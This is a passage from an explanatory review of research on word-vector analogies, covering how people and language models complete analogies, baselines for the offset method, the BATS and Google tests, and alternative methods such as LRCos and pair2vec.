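| Qwen3-32B | +0.006 (not significant) | −0.10 |

A positive gap means the judges preferred the model's answers to people's. Five of the six models had a significant advantage, but even the largest gap is only 3 per cent of the scale's range.

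The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answer from people with the most common answer from the models. Two models then scored slightly below people. The models had done better overall mainly because they gave fewer poor answers. Their most common answer made up 85 per cent of the total, compared with 64 per cent for people, even after the researchers removed answers that only one person had given.

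Part of this contrast comes from the set-up. The human answers came from about 30 people, while each model answered 40 times by itself, so the human answers should vary more. The settings for the open models also excluded the least probable words, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

Some of the material might have been in the models' training data. The SemEval pairs date from 2012, and Peterson (2020) released the human answers publicly in *Data for: Parallelograms revisited*. But copying those answers could not explain everything, because the judges rated 1,869 answers that models had given and people had not, and 217 of them scored higher than the best human answer to the same question. Some of the 217 probably scored higher by luck, since a gap of half a point means little with eight to ten ratings per answer. For example, "monarch" beat "king" by half a point, 4.00 to 3.50,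 as the answer to diary : person :: crown : ?.

### Differences between relations

The small average advantage hides large differences between relations. The gap was almost zero for contraries such as happy : sad :: black : white, because people and models nearly always gave the same answer. It was 0.35 points for the relation between an object and its state. For novice : inexperience :: child : ?, models tended to answer "immaturity", while the most common human answer was "youth". Both are states of a child, but immaturity is also a shortcoming, like inexperience.

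People's and models' answers differed almost as much on the relation between a time and an associated item, but the gap in ratings was −0.05 and not significant. Given infancy : cradle :: childhood : ?, people named beds and models named places to play, and both kinds of answer fit.

The gap was also insignificant, at −0.07, for the relation between a representation and what it represents. In diary : person, the person can be the diary's author or its subject. People completed diary : person :: biography : ? with "author" and models with "subject", and the judges preferred "author". For backdrop : vista :: documentary : ?, the judges preferred the models' "reality" (5.6) to people's "story" (5.0) and "film" (3.8). Such differences roughly cancelled out across the relation.

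Liu and colleagues include cause and effect in their chart of the gaps but do not single it out in the discussion. The earlier example, enigma : puzzlement :: explosion : ?, suggests why one effect can be a better answer than another. Shock and chaos are both effects of an explosion, but only shock is a state of mind, as puzzlement is. The judges seem to have responded to a narrower relation than "cause and effect".

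### Which answers the judges preferred

Liu and colleagues next asked what the better answers had in common. For every answer, they calculated the cosine between the two GloVe offsets, cos(b − a, d − c), to measure how well the four words form a parallelogram. They also measured the answer's similarity to c, its score under the nearest-neighbour rule, and how common the word is in English. They then tested which differences on these measures between a model's answers and people's answers predicted the difference in ratings.

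The models' lead on the parallelogram measure clearly predicted their lead on ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in the first went with an increase of 0.21 to 0.23 standard deviations in the second. Similarity to c had a small effect in the opposite direction (−0.10), and the nearest-neighbour score had no effect. The models also did better where they used rarer words (−0.19 for word frequency). Among the most common answers alone, the models no longer had an overall advantage, but the parallelogram effect was about as strong (0.19 to 0.23).

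The language models may not work out their answers by adding offsets. Parallelograms in word vectors from inside the four open models predicted the ratings much less well than parallelograms in GloVe did, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09 against 0.19 for GloVe. The open models' coefficients were even lower when the words appeared in the full analogy.

The ratings are an imperfect measure of quality because judges tend to favour the most obvious reading of a relation. For sing : dirge :: cook : ?, they preferred "meal" to "feast", although a dirge is a kind of song much as a feast is a kind of meal.

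### Two ways to rank the rules

The 2026 study also repeated the comparison of the three rules, and the similarity rule again did best overall. On average, the parallelogram rule ranked human answers 27,264 places lower than the similarity rule did, and ranked the models' answers 13,355 places lower.

These averages depend heavily on a few extreme misses. One per cent of the answers accounts for half of the parallelogram's average rank for people and 80 per cent of it for the models. An answer ranked 50,000th adds ten times as much to the average as one ranked 5,000th, although the difference has no practical importance. The parallelogram placed more of the human answers within any cut-off up to about 33rd place than the similarity rule did, and more of the models' answers up to about 80th.

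### GloVe vectors tuned to form parallelograms

Liu and colleagues reasoned that if forming a parallelogram makes an analogy good, vectors that form parallelograms more exactly should predict people's answers better. For each of 81 types of relation, they wrote about fifteen word pairs and had the language model Claude Opus 4.8 suggest roughly forty more. They removed any pair that appeared in the analogies that people or models had completed, and combined the remaining 4,422 pairs into 123,454 analogies. They then trained a single transformation of all the GloVe vectors that brought b − a + c closer to d.

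| Parallelogram rule | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers ranked first | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Human answers in the top ten | 22.4% | 29.9% |
| Models' answers ranked first | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Models' answers in the top ten | 27.3% | 38.0% |

Tuning doubled the share of answers ranked first. After tuning, the parallelogram stayed ahead of the similarity rule up to 93rd place for human answers and up to about 70,900th place for the models' answers. The similarity rule still had the better average rank for both sets of answers.

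The correlation with the judges' ratings also rose, from 0.16 to 0.24, when the researchers scored each answer by its similarity to b − a + c. It rose less, from 0.19 to 0.22, when they used the cosine between the two offsets.

Liu and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that the judges respond to the geometry of relations and not to some peculiarity of GloVe. But the training pairs came from the same family of relations as the test questions, so the transformation may instead have learned what those particular relations look like, much as BART did from its twenty examples. Removing the test pairs prevents simple memorisation but does not rule this out. Tuning on some relations and testing on different ones would distinguish the two explanations.

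### Producing analogies and judging them

The parallelogram remains a weak account of how people produce analogies. Peterson and colleagues suggested that hurried or confused participants might fall back on similar words, but the similarity rule also best predicted the full range of answers from the language models, which were under no time pressure. Liu and colleagues offer the better explanation that a good answer usually resembles the third word anyway. For example, "queen" has the right relation to "king" and is also very similar to it.

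Their claim that the parallelogram captures what makes an analogy good has more support, but the effect is modest. Even with the tuned vectors, the correlation is 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

The analysis also pools all twenty relations, so the effect may be confined to some of them. In the earlier ratings of relational similarity, the cosine between offsets did well on pairs like farmer : tractor but failed completely on opposites. Yet happy : sad :: black : white is an excellent analogy that nearly everyone completes in the same way, and parallel offsets are unlikely to be what makes it good. Separate results for each relation would show which ones the claim holds for.

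The experiments on order are a further difficulty, because a lack of skill at producing analogies cannot explain their results. People in these experiments rated analogies that the researchers had already put together. The parallelogram measure gives angry : smile and exhausted : run the same score in both orders, but people's ratings differed by 2.4 points.

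## Scores obtained without using the relation

A rule that ignores the first word pair predicted people's answers slightly better than the parallelogram did. Something similar could inflate the test scores, since an embedding might answer plural questions correctly just because "dogs" is the word nearest to "dog", regardless of the offset from "cat" to "cats". Linzen checked this in 2016 by scoring the offset method on the Google questions with parts of the method removed, using skip-gram vectors trained on web text and Wikipedia.

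### When the question words are allowed as answers

When Linzen dropped the rule that excludes a, b and c as answers, the word nearest to b − a + c was c in 93 per cent of cases, b in another 5 per cent, and a new word, right or wrong, in only about 2 per cent.

Accuracy drops less with other vectors, but still sharply. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the Google test with the ready-made word2vec vectors. Accuracy fell from 74 to 21 per cent, and the category-weighted average fell from 71 to 21 per cent. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found a drop from 71.9 to 19.4 per cent with GloVe.

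Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) broke the effect down by type of relation in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, using GloVe vectors and the BATS questions. The last column counts an answer as correct if the expected word ranks in the top three.

| Relations | Question words barred (%) | Allowed (%) | Allowed, top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 59.5 | 10.5 | 72.2 |
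| Encyclopedic | 26.3 | 10.8 | 36.7 |
| Lexicographic | 10.2 | 2.1 | 16.7 |
| Derivational | 8.2 | 0.3 | 10.4 |
| All | 26.1 | 6.0 | 34.0 |

Inflection's lead over encyclopedic relations disappears in the second column and returns in the third. For most inflectional questions, the expected word is evidently near the top of the list, below one or two of the question words.

Linzen, Schluter and Rogers and her co-authors all suspected that the offset is too short to carry c to a different word. *Analogies minus analogy test* shows that this cannot be the reason. If the step from a to b is short, the step from c to the expected answer d should be short too, and in practice the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is their direction. For vectors of length 1, d beats c only if

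(b − a) · (d − c) > 1 − c · d.

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of d − c. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition is met when the cosine between them is above 0.5, meaning an angle of less than 60 degrees. The same paper reports a mean cosine of 0.295 between the offsets of inflectional pairs in word2vec, and lower means for the other types. Offsets can therefore have much in common and still fall well short of what the unrestricted test requires.

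A high score does not justify concluding that the offsets are parallel, because the rule excluding the three question words removes exactly those answers that would show how far from parallel they are. The rule is reasonable for solving puzzles, since, as Linzen concedes, any sensible person would also rule out those words.

The rule against returning a question word can also produce misleading results. For man : doctor :: woman : ?, the ready-made word2vec vectors give "gynecologist", and for he : doctor :: she : ? they give "nurse". Researchers have used such answers as evidence of gender bias. When the program is allowed to return question words, the answer is "doctor" in both cases. Nissim and colleagues do not doubt that embeddings contain human biases, but they object to blaming the vectors for not giving an answer that the code excludes. The rule also makes some BATS questions impossible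 to answer correctly. The right answer to snow : white :: sugar : ? is "white", which the rule excludes.

### Linzen's baselines

A baseline here is a simpler procedure that leaves out some of the information in the question. Linzen compared the offset method with three of them, all with the question words barred:

| Procedure | Returns the word nearest to |
|---|---|
| Offset method | b − a + c |
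| Nearest neighbour | c |
| Ignoring the first word | b + c |
| Offset applied backwards | c − (b − a) |

The nearest-neighbour baseline is the similarity rule that Peterson and colleagues tested on people's answers. The baseline that leaves out a selects a word similar to both b and c. For Athens : Greece :: Oslo : ?, Norway fits rather well because it is similar to both Greece and Oslo. The backwards baseline is designed to move in the wrong direction.

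To see how these can succeed, take any rival x to the expected answer d. For vectors of length 1, the offset method prefers d when

c · (d − x) + (b − a) · (d − x) > 0.

The first term is the part of d's score that comes from its similarity to c, and the second is the part that comes from the offset. The nearest-neighbour baseline uses only the first term, and the backwards baseline subtracts the second term instead of adding it.

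Suppose that in cat : cats :: dog : ?, "dogs" has a cosine of 0.8 with "dog", the closest rival, "puppy", has 0.6, and the offset adds 0.1 to the lead of "dogs". That lead is then 0.3 with the offset, 0.2 without it and 0.1 with the offset reversed. "Dogs" wins in all three cases, so a correct answer is no evidence that the offset was needed. The question would test the offset only if "puppy" had a higher cosine with "dog" than "dogs" did.

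Plurals were much like this example. The nearest neighbour of the singular noun was the expected plural 70 per cent of the time. Even the backwards offset, which moves in the wrong direction, scored 45 per cent, while a random guess from the vocabulary is almost never right. According to Rogers and colleagues, the full offset method added only about ten points to the nearest-neighbour score.

Plurals were the most extreme case of scoring well without the relation. The offset method beat every baseline in all 14 categories, but its margin varied widely, and the baselines did poorly on superlatives. In ten categories, ignoring only the first word of the first pair gave better results than ignoring the whole pair. The pair's second word therefore helps, but partly by showing what kind of word to look for rather than how the two words are related.

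### Reversed questions

Linzen also reversed every question, so that "debug : debugging :: scream : ?" became "debugging : debug :: screaming : ?" This changes only the sign of the offset, so accuracy should stay the same if it depends only on how parallel the offsets are.

Accuracy fell in most categories, by 11 percentage points on average. The largest drop was for American cities and states, from 69 to 17 per cent. For common capitals, accuracy fell from 90 to 53 per cent.

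Swapping a with b and c with d changes neither side of the inequality that determines whether d beats c, so the expected answer leads or trails the starting word by the same amount in either direction. The difference in accuracy between the two directions must come from the other words in the vocabulary. For example, other cities may be more likely to outscore the expected answer when the search starts from Norway and looks for a city than when it starts from Oslo and looks for a country.

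Linzen's figures support this explanation. Across the 14 categories, the change in the offset method's accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour baseline, which does not use the offset. The correlation is imprecise with so few categories, but it suggests that the test does not measure offsets alone.

The result for American cities needs more caution. Linzen attributes it to the many-to-one relation between cities and states, which makes a constant offset unlikely. But the offsets are equally inconsistent in both directions, so the many-to-one relation cannot by itself explain why one direction is so much harder. Ambiguity probably matters more. Houston is in only one state, but Texas has several large cities, and exact matching accepts only one of them. Common capitals are better evidence because each country in that category has one capital.

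### Three sets of vectors with similar averages

Linzen compared three sets of skip-gram vectors, with context windows of two, five and ten words on either side. The offset method's scores are percentages, and its lead over two of the baselines is in percentage points.

| Window | Offset method | Lead over ignoring the first word | Lead over nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53 | 41 | 42 |
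| 5 words | 60 | 29 | 36 |
| 10 words | 58 | 26 | 33 |

The averages for windows of two and ten words are only five points apart, but the two sets of vectors do well on different relations. On verb pairs such as decrease : decreases, the narrow window scored 70 per cent and the wide one 44. On American cities, the narrow window scored 42 and the wide one 68. The wide window has the higher average, so someone who used that score to choose vectors for grammar would have picked the weaker set. Gladkova and colleagues looked for the same division between grammar and world knowledge in their SVD vectors and did not find it, so it may depend on the training method.

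The narrow-window vectors have the lowest average score but the largest lead over both baselines, and Linzen concludes that they give the most evidence for consistent offsets. However, the lead is an imperfect measure because a low baseline leaves more room for improvement. Subtracting the leads from the scores shows that the nearest-neighbour baseline reached 11 per cent with the narrow window, 24 with the middle one and 25 with the wide one. As a percentage of the questions that baseline missed, the offset method's leads are 47, 47 and 44, which are almost the same. Against the baseline that ignores only the first word, the percentages are 47, 42 and 38, in the same order as Linzen's. His conclusion is therefore reasonable but less secure than the raw leads suggest. The table does show clearly that the narrow-window vectors rank last mainly because related words are less often each other's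 neighbours in them.

### Accuracy and the distance to the answer

If the neighbourhood of c matters so much, accuracy should depend on how similar c and the expected answer are. Rogers and her co-authors sorted the BATS questions by that similarity:

| Cosine between c and the answer | GloVe accuracy (%) | word2vec accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 17.3 | 6.3 |
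| 0.5–0.6 | 29.7 | 27.2 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 85.5 | 83.5 |

With GloVe, c was among the ten nearest neighbours of the expected answer in 36.5 per cent of questions. Accuracy on these questions was 53.3 per cent, and they account for about three quarters of all correct answers. In another 41.6 per cent of questions, c ranked 90th or lower, and accuracy on those was 6.5 per cent.

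Rogers and her co-authors conclude that an analogy score mainly reflects whether the test happens to use relations whose words lie close together in the given embedding. No embedding can do well on all relations on such a test, because a word takes part in far more relations than it can have close neighbours. The 2025 review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* still lists this dependence on closeness among the main problems with the offset method.

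The table does not fully prove this, because it pools forty relations and the closest pairs are mostly inflections, which may also have the most parallel offsets. If they do, closeness and offset consistency rise together, and the figures cannot separate their effects.

In the same paper, Rogers and her co-authors kept the target pair marry : remarry and varied the first pair among verbs with the prefix "re-". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" stayed the same, so only the offset could change the result. Of the ten first pairs they print, only apply : reapply led to "remarry". Acquire : reacquire gave "fiancée", engage : reengage gave "eloped", and appear : reappear gave "marries". In most cases, the scores of right and wrong answers were only a few hundredths apart. Offsets for the same prefix evidently vary enough to change the answer, even though the rule for forming the word is regular.

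### Relations that gain from vector arithmetic

Linzen tested only the Google categories. Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, applied a similar comparison to 152,251 questions in 147 categories from the Google, Microsoft, SemEval and BATS data. They trained word2vec on Wikipedia.

They measured reciprocal rank instead of accuracy. It is 1 when the expected word comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, 1/3 when it comes third and so on, so near misses still add to the score. Their baseline ranks the expected word by its similarity to b alone and to c alone, and keeps the better rank. This favors the baseline, because choosing the better rank requires knowing the expected word. The gain is the offset method's mean reciprocal rank minus the baseline's.

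Named entities such as capitals gained 0.420 on average, inflections 0.345 and derivations 0.106. The average gain for all other relations of meaning, 95 categories in total, was zero to three decimal places. The only clear exception was the relation between male and female terms, the source of the king and queen example.

Individual categories differed a great deal within these groups:

| Category | Baseline | Offset method | Gain |
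|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals (Google) | 0.200 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| follow : follows (BATS) | 0.239 | 0.843 | 0.604 |
| Superlatives (Google) | 0.113 | 0.713 | 0.600 |
| Gender (Google) | 0.618 | 0.933 | 0.316 |
| US cities and states (Google) | 0.486 | 0.774 | 0.288 |
| Plural nouns (Google) | 0.711 | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| Opposite directions (SemEval) | 0.535 | 0.421 | −0.114 |

Plurals and verb forms such as "follows" have almost the same final score, but the offset contributes more than four times as much to the score for verb forms. For opposite directions, the expected word ranks lower after the offset than it does as a plain neighbour.

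Among derivational affixes, those that mainly change a word's part of speech, such as -ly, -ness and -ment, gained more than those that mainly change its meaning, such as re-, un- and -less.

The large gain for capitals does not show whether there is a "capital of" direction. Finley and colleagues compared the offset method with similarity to b or to c, but not to both at once. In Linzen's experiment, choosing a word near both Greece and Oslo was enough to get much of the accuracy on common capitals, especially with the wide window. These analogies may therefore be solvable by finding a country associated with Oslo, without using the "capital of" relation.

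Mahajan and colleagues included a nearest-neighbour baseline in their more recent BATS experiments, but only for a single question word. With word2vec, the baseline scored 39.4 per cent on inflection, about half the offset method's score, and 6.6 per cent on lexicographic relations, slightly more than the offset method. With ada-002, it scored 27.6 per cent on inflection, just over a third of the offset method's score, and 9.0 per cent on lexicographic relations, almost the same as the offset method.

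### True pairs and shuffled pairs

Baselines show how much of a score can be obtained without the offset, but they do not measure the offsets themselves. *Analogies minus analogy test* explains why the obvious measure, which it calls the offset concentration score, is misleading. This score is the average cosine between the offsets of all the pairs in a category.

Suppose that the vectors for countries cluster around a point A and those for capitals around a point B. Write each country as A + uᵢ and its capital as B + vᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ stand for whatever is particular to that country and that city. The offset of a true pair is

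(B − A) + (vᵢ − uᵢ),

and the offset from country i to the capital of another country, j, is

(B − A) + (vⱼ − uᵢ).

The offsets from France to Beijing and from China to Paris both contain B − A, the difference between the centres of the country and capital clusters. If the clusters are far apart, this shared part dominates and the two offsets are nearly parallel, although both pairs are mismatched. The offsets then distinguish capitals from countries as a class, but don't show which capital belongs to which country. Schluter had made much the same argument. Training on neighbouring words gives a reason for nationalities to cluster and for languages to cluster, but no obvious reason for each nationality to line up with its language.

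True pairs will have more parallel offsets than mismatched ones only if vᵢ and uᵢ tend to cancel, which requires Paris to differ from other capitals in roughly the way France differs from other countries. The pairing consistency score measures whether this happens. It takes four steps:

1. Calculate the cosine between every two offsets in the category.
2. Keep the first words in place, shuffle the second words so that no true pair remains, and calculate the cosines again.
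3. Find the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the true set is larger than one drawn from the shuffled set.
4. Repeat with 50 shuffles and take the average.

If the true cosines were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shuffled ones 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the true cosine would be larger in seven of the nine comparisons, for a score of 0.78. A score of 0.5 means true pairs are no more parallel than shuffled ones, and 1 means every true cosine exceeds every shuffled one.

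The table gives the results for the ready-made word2vec vectors on BATS, with GloVe's pairing consistency for comparison.

| Relations | Accuracy (%) | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled | Pairing consistency | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 68.6 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| Derivational | 15.8 | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 0.710 |
| Encyclopedic | 19.8 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 0.623 |
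| Lexicographic | 6.3 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 0.550 |

Inflection stays well ahead, but encyclopedic relations drop below derivation despite their higher accuracy and mean cosine. Shuffling removes more than 60 per cent of the mean cosine for inflection but only about 14 per cent for encyclopedic relations, so most of the apparent common direction in encyclopedic relations comes from the separation between classes of words. The control experiments confirm that a raw cosine proves little. Randomly pairing the first words of derivational categories with second words from other types of relation gave a mean cosine of 0.173, higher than the mean for the true derivational pairs.

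Ranking the models by pairing consistency also changes their order. ConceptNet Numberbatch, an embedding that draws on a hand-built network of general knowledge, scored 36.0 per cent on inflectional analogies, about half of word2vec's score. But its pairing consistency on inflection was 0.924, the highest of the six embeddings, and its consistency was also higher than word2vec's on the other three types.

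Pairing consistency measures how often true pairs are more parallel, not by how much, so a small but dependable difference can produce a high score. The published figures are also averages over ten relations per type. Capitals may score well above the encyclopedic average of 0.559 and animals' dens below it, as happens with accuracy, so that low average should not be taken as the score for capitals.

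### The real part of the inflectional advantage

In Mahajan and colleagues' word2vec results, the offset method scores 77.5 per cent on inflectional relations and 6.2 per cent on lexicographic ones, a gap of 71 percentage points. The nearest-neighbour baseline, which does not use the relation, scores 39.4 and 6.6 per cent, a gap of 33 points. As a rough estimate, a little under half of the advantage for inflectional relations can therefore be obtained without using the relation. With GloVe, the share is about 40 per cent.

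The part of the score that can be obtained without the offset reflects a real property of the vectors. "Dog" and "dogs" are close together because they occur in similar contexts. This is evidence of similarity, but the test counts it as evidence of a relation. The rule against repeating a question word turns that closeness into correct answers by excluding the one word that is closer, "dog" itself.

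Closeness and consistency are also partly linked. Two words that differ in number and little else will be close, and their offset will resemble those of other such pairs. *Analogies minus analogy test* found that the relations with the most similar word pairs also had the highest pairing consistency. Subtracting the baseline may therefore remove some genuine regularity along with the artefact, which makes the estimate of the genuine part conservative.

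Verb forms and superlatives provide the best evidence for a real advantage, because their baselines are low and their gains are large. Plurals, the textbook example of an easy relation, provide weak evidence, because the nearest neighbour is the correct answer to most of the questions. Pairing consistency also shows a real advantage over encyclopedic relations as a group, and a larger one than the accuracy figures alone would justify.

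## Other ways of reading a relation from the same vectors

A low analogy score may mean either that the vectors lack the information or that they contain it in a form the offset method cannot retrieve. With skip-gram, the offset method correctly answers only 11.2 per cent of the derivational questions in BATS, but the offsets of true derivational pairs are clearly more parallel than those of shuffled pairs, so the vectors must contain some of the information. Drozd and colleagues investigated this by keeping the vectors fixed and changing the method used to find the answer.

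### Averaging the offset over many pairs

The offset method takes the relation from a single example, along with that example's peculiarities. "Queen" is also the name of a rock group, so the step from "king" to "queen" includes differences that have nothing to do with gender. The simplest remedy, 3CosAvg, averages the offset over m example pairs:

answer = argmax cos(d, c + (1/m) Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ)).

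Averaging over several pairs tends to cancel out differences peculiar to one pair and keep those common to all. With skip-gram, averaging added 8.8 percentage points on inflectional relations, 8.1 on encyclopedic, 4.0 on derivational and only 0.5 on lexicographic ones, so unlucky examples are not the main reason for the low lexicographic scores.

Drozd and colleagues also tried comparing the two offsets directly, with cos(b − a, d − c). This measure had ranked SemEval pairs better than the offset method, but it did much worse here, scoring 14.9 per cent on inflection and 0.8 per cent on both derivation and lexicographic relations. It ignores how far d is from c, and in a vocabulary of 300,000 words, many unrelated words probably lie in roughly the right direction from c.

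### Combining similarity with a word class

The second alternative, LRCos, replaces the offset with a classifier. For country : capital, it works as follows:

1. Take the second words of the example pairs (Paris, Tokyo, Beijing) as members of the target class.
2. Take the first words (France, Japan, China) and an equal number of random words as non-members.
3. Train a logistic regression to estimate, from a word's vector alone, the probability P(d) that the word d belongs to the target class.
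4. Answer with the word that has the highest value of P(d) × cos(d, c).

Suppose the relation pairs an adjective with its noun in -ness, and the question word is "happy". With invented figures, "happily" might have a cosine of 0.7 with "happy" and a probability of 0.1 of belonging to the class of -ness nouns, which multiply to a score of 0.07. "Sadness" might have a cosine of 0.4 and a probability of 0.95, for a score of 0.38, and "happiness" 0.6 and 0.9, for 0.54. "Happiness" scores highest, although "happily" is closer to "happy" and "sadness" is more likely to belong to the class.

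Drozd and colleagues held out two of the 50 pairs in a category at a time and learned the relation from the other 48. Each pair's first word is used as a question once, so a category has 50 questions under 3CosAvg and LRCos, and one answer changes the category's score by two percentage points. The table gives skip-gram's accuracy on BATS in per cent.

| Relations | Offset method | 3CosAvg | LRCos | Gain from offset method to LRCos (points) |
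|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 | 26.2 |
| Derivational | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| Lexicographic | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 | 6.3 |

Derivational relations gain most from the better method. Their accuracy quadruples, so much of their low score came from the offset method and not from the vectors. The better method raises the average, but it also widens the gap between inflectional and lexicographic relations from 51.9 to 71.8 points. The gain on inflectional relations equals two thirds of the questions that the offset method missed, compared with only 7 per cent for lexicographic relations.

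The large derivational gain is specific to skip-gram. With GloVe, LRCos raised accuracy by only 6.8 points on derivational relations and by 14.7 on inflectional ones. With the SVD vectors, accuracy rose by about 21 points on every type except lexicographic relations. The gap between inflectional and lexicographic relations widened with all three kinds of vectors.

Changing the method can also change which vectors score best. On the Google test, LRCos raised the category-weighted average of the SVD vectors by 23 points, to 72.6 per cent, but GloVe's by only 3 points, to 70.9. GloVe went from 18 points ahead to slightly behind. Its question-weighted average fell by 6 points, so whether LRCos works better than the offset method for GloVe depends on the choice of average.

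LRCos still made some errors of closeness. Given ask : asks :: happen : ?, it produced "realizes", which has the right ending but the wrong stem. In the verb category follow : follows, such partly correct answers rose from 7 to 18 per cent of all answers, while correct ones rose from 35 to 78 per cent.

### Why synonyms have no target class

The classifier takes one word at a time. A word ending in -ness can be recognised by itself, and the vectors of such words evidently have something in common. Being a synonym, however, is a property of a pair. The second words in the BATS synonym pairs include a verb ("cry"), a noun ("automobile") and an adjective ("faithful"). Almost any word is a synonym of some other word, so nothing in the vector for "faithful" could identify it as a member of the class.

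If the classifier gives every word about the same probability, LRCos returns the nearest neighbour of c. That neighbour may be a synonym, but it may also be an antonym or another word from the same subject. The lexicographic score of 15.4 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the vectors, especially as Köper and colleagues' vectors did well on multiple-choice synonym questions.

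LRCos also ignores how the examples are paired. Swapping the capitals in the training list, so that Tokyo went with France and Paris with Japan, would leave the classifier unchanged. The same is true of 3CosAvg, because

(1/m) Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ) = b̄ − ā,

where b̄ and ā are the averages of the second and first words. Both methods learn only what distinguishes one class of words from another, and they depend on closeness to c to find the right member. For plurals this is nearly enough, since the plural noun closest to "dog" is usually "dogs". A high LRCos score shows that the answer is recoverable from the vectors, but not that the vectors contain a consistent step from each word to its partner.

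### What a trained classifier adds

Labelled examples can also give a method knowledge that the vectors lack, as with BART. Drozd and colleagues acknowledge a version of this objection, that a machine-learning method might be too good at ignoring noise to test embeddings. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, describe the general problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to find a property in a network's vectors. A probe may learn to do the task itself, and its success then overstates what the network represents.

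Earlier work suggests two remedies. One is a control task, in which the same probe learns an arbitrary labelling of the same material. If the probe does almost as well on the arbitrary labels, its success on the real task proves little. The other is to limit how much the probe can learn.

LRCos is partly protected against overfitting because it is tested on pairs it has not seen. With 48 positive examples and several hundred numbers per vector, a classifier could separate almost any list of words from the rest, but training on an arbitrary list would not help it recognise a new member. It can therefore recognise "happiness" after training on other words in -ness only if those words have similar vectors.

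The safeguard is weaker when different questions have the same answer. According to Xia and Kalita, the correct answers in the BATS category on famous people's nationalities begin with only 13 different tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes), compared with 47 in the verb + able category. After training on the other 48 people, a classifier has probably seen nearly every nationality in the answers. It can then favor those few words without having learned what nationalities have in common.

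The same concern applies to occupations, where LRCos raised the SVD vectors' accuracy from 10.6 to 52.0 per cent. Drozd and colleagues do not report the score from always giving the most common answer in the training pairs, which would be a useful control. The encyclopedic gains are therefore less certain than the derivational ones, where almost every answer is a different word.

### Vectors for pairs of words

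Another option is to give each pair of words its own vector, since a word is a synonym or a part only in relation to another word. In *pair2vec*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2018) trained a four-layer neural network that takes the vectors of two words and their entry-by-entry product and outputs one vector for the pair.

The network learns from the words that surround a pair in Wikipedia. A sentence containing "neither hot nor cold", for example, might yield the pattern "neither X nor Y" for the pair "hot" and "cold". Training makes the pair's vector similar to the vector of that pattern and dissimilar to those of random patterns. It also replaces one word of the pair with a similar but wrong one. Replacing "Oregon" with "California", for instance, teaches the network that "X is located in Y" fits Portland and Oregon but not Portland and California, which is information about pairing that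 LRCos doesn't use.

To answer BATS questions, Joshi and colleagues combined the pair vectors r with the offset method:

score(d) = α cos(r(a, b), r(c, d)) + (1 − α) cos(b − a + c, d).

Setting α to 0 uses only the offset method, and setting it to 1 uses only the pair vectors. The single-word vectors were trained with fastText on the same Wikipedia text. In relative terms, combining the two methods raised accuracy by 356 per cent on encyclopedic relations and by 51 per cent on lexicographic relations. The table shows some of the ten relations with the largest gains in percentage points.

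| Relation | Offset method (%) | With pair2vec (%) | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 1.2 | 86.1 | 0.9 |
| Person and occupation | 1.8 | 44.6 | 0.8 |
| Person and nationality | 0.1 | 42.0 | 0.9 |
| Country and language | 4.0 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| follows : followed | 49.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 |
| life : lifeless | 4.8 | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| sea : water | 3.8 | 14.5 | 0.6 |

The 356 per cent figure is high largely because the starting point was weak. Other vectors reached 70 to 80 per cent on the BATS capitals with the offset method alone, so fastText's 1.2 per cent is a poor measure of what single-word vectors can do. Choosing the best α for each relation also favors the combination.

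The improvement on sea : water, the relation between a thing and its substance, is more informative because other single-word vectors also did poorly on it. This relation is the only lexicographic one among the ten with the largest gains, and its final accuracy is still low. Combining the pair vectors with the offset method more than tripled the method's accuracy on life : lifeless, although the pair vectors alone scored zero.

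Pair2vec collects evidence from the text about which words come between the two members of a pair, which word2vec and fastText discard. Strictly, then, it does not read a relation from existing vectors. Its gains show that the text contains more information about some relations than the offset method retrieves, but not that the single-word vectors already contained that information.

### Offsets in two subspaces of a language model

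A language model's vectors contain much that is irrelevant to any one analogy. The vectors for "boat", for example, may include its meaning, spelling, part of speech and what is likely to follow it. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) suspected that this extra information interferes with the offset method, and they tried to separate meaning from spelling in Meta's Llama-2-7b.

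Feucht and colleagues used two groups of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. Earlier work had found that "concept" heads copy what a word means and "token" heads copy its exact form. Each head multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix to extract the information it copies. They added up the matrices of the top 80 heads in a group, applied the sum L to every word's vector x, and performed the usual arithmetic on the resulting vectors Lx.

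For analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, accuracy rose from 47 per cent with the raw vectors to 80 per cent with the concept matrix. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself when prompted with five examples. The best matrix depended on the relation:

- The concept matrix worked best for capitals and for gendered family words such as uncle : aunt.
- The token matrix worked best for grammatical changes of spelling such as code : coding.
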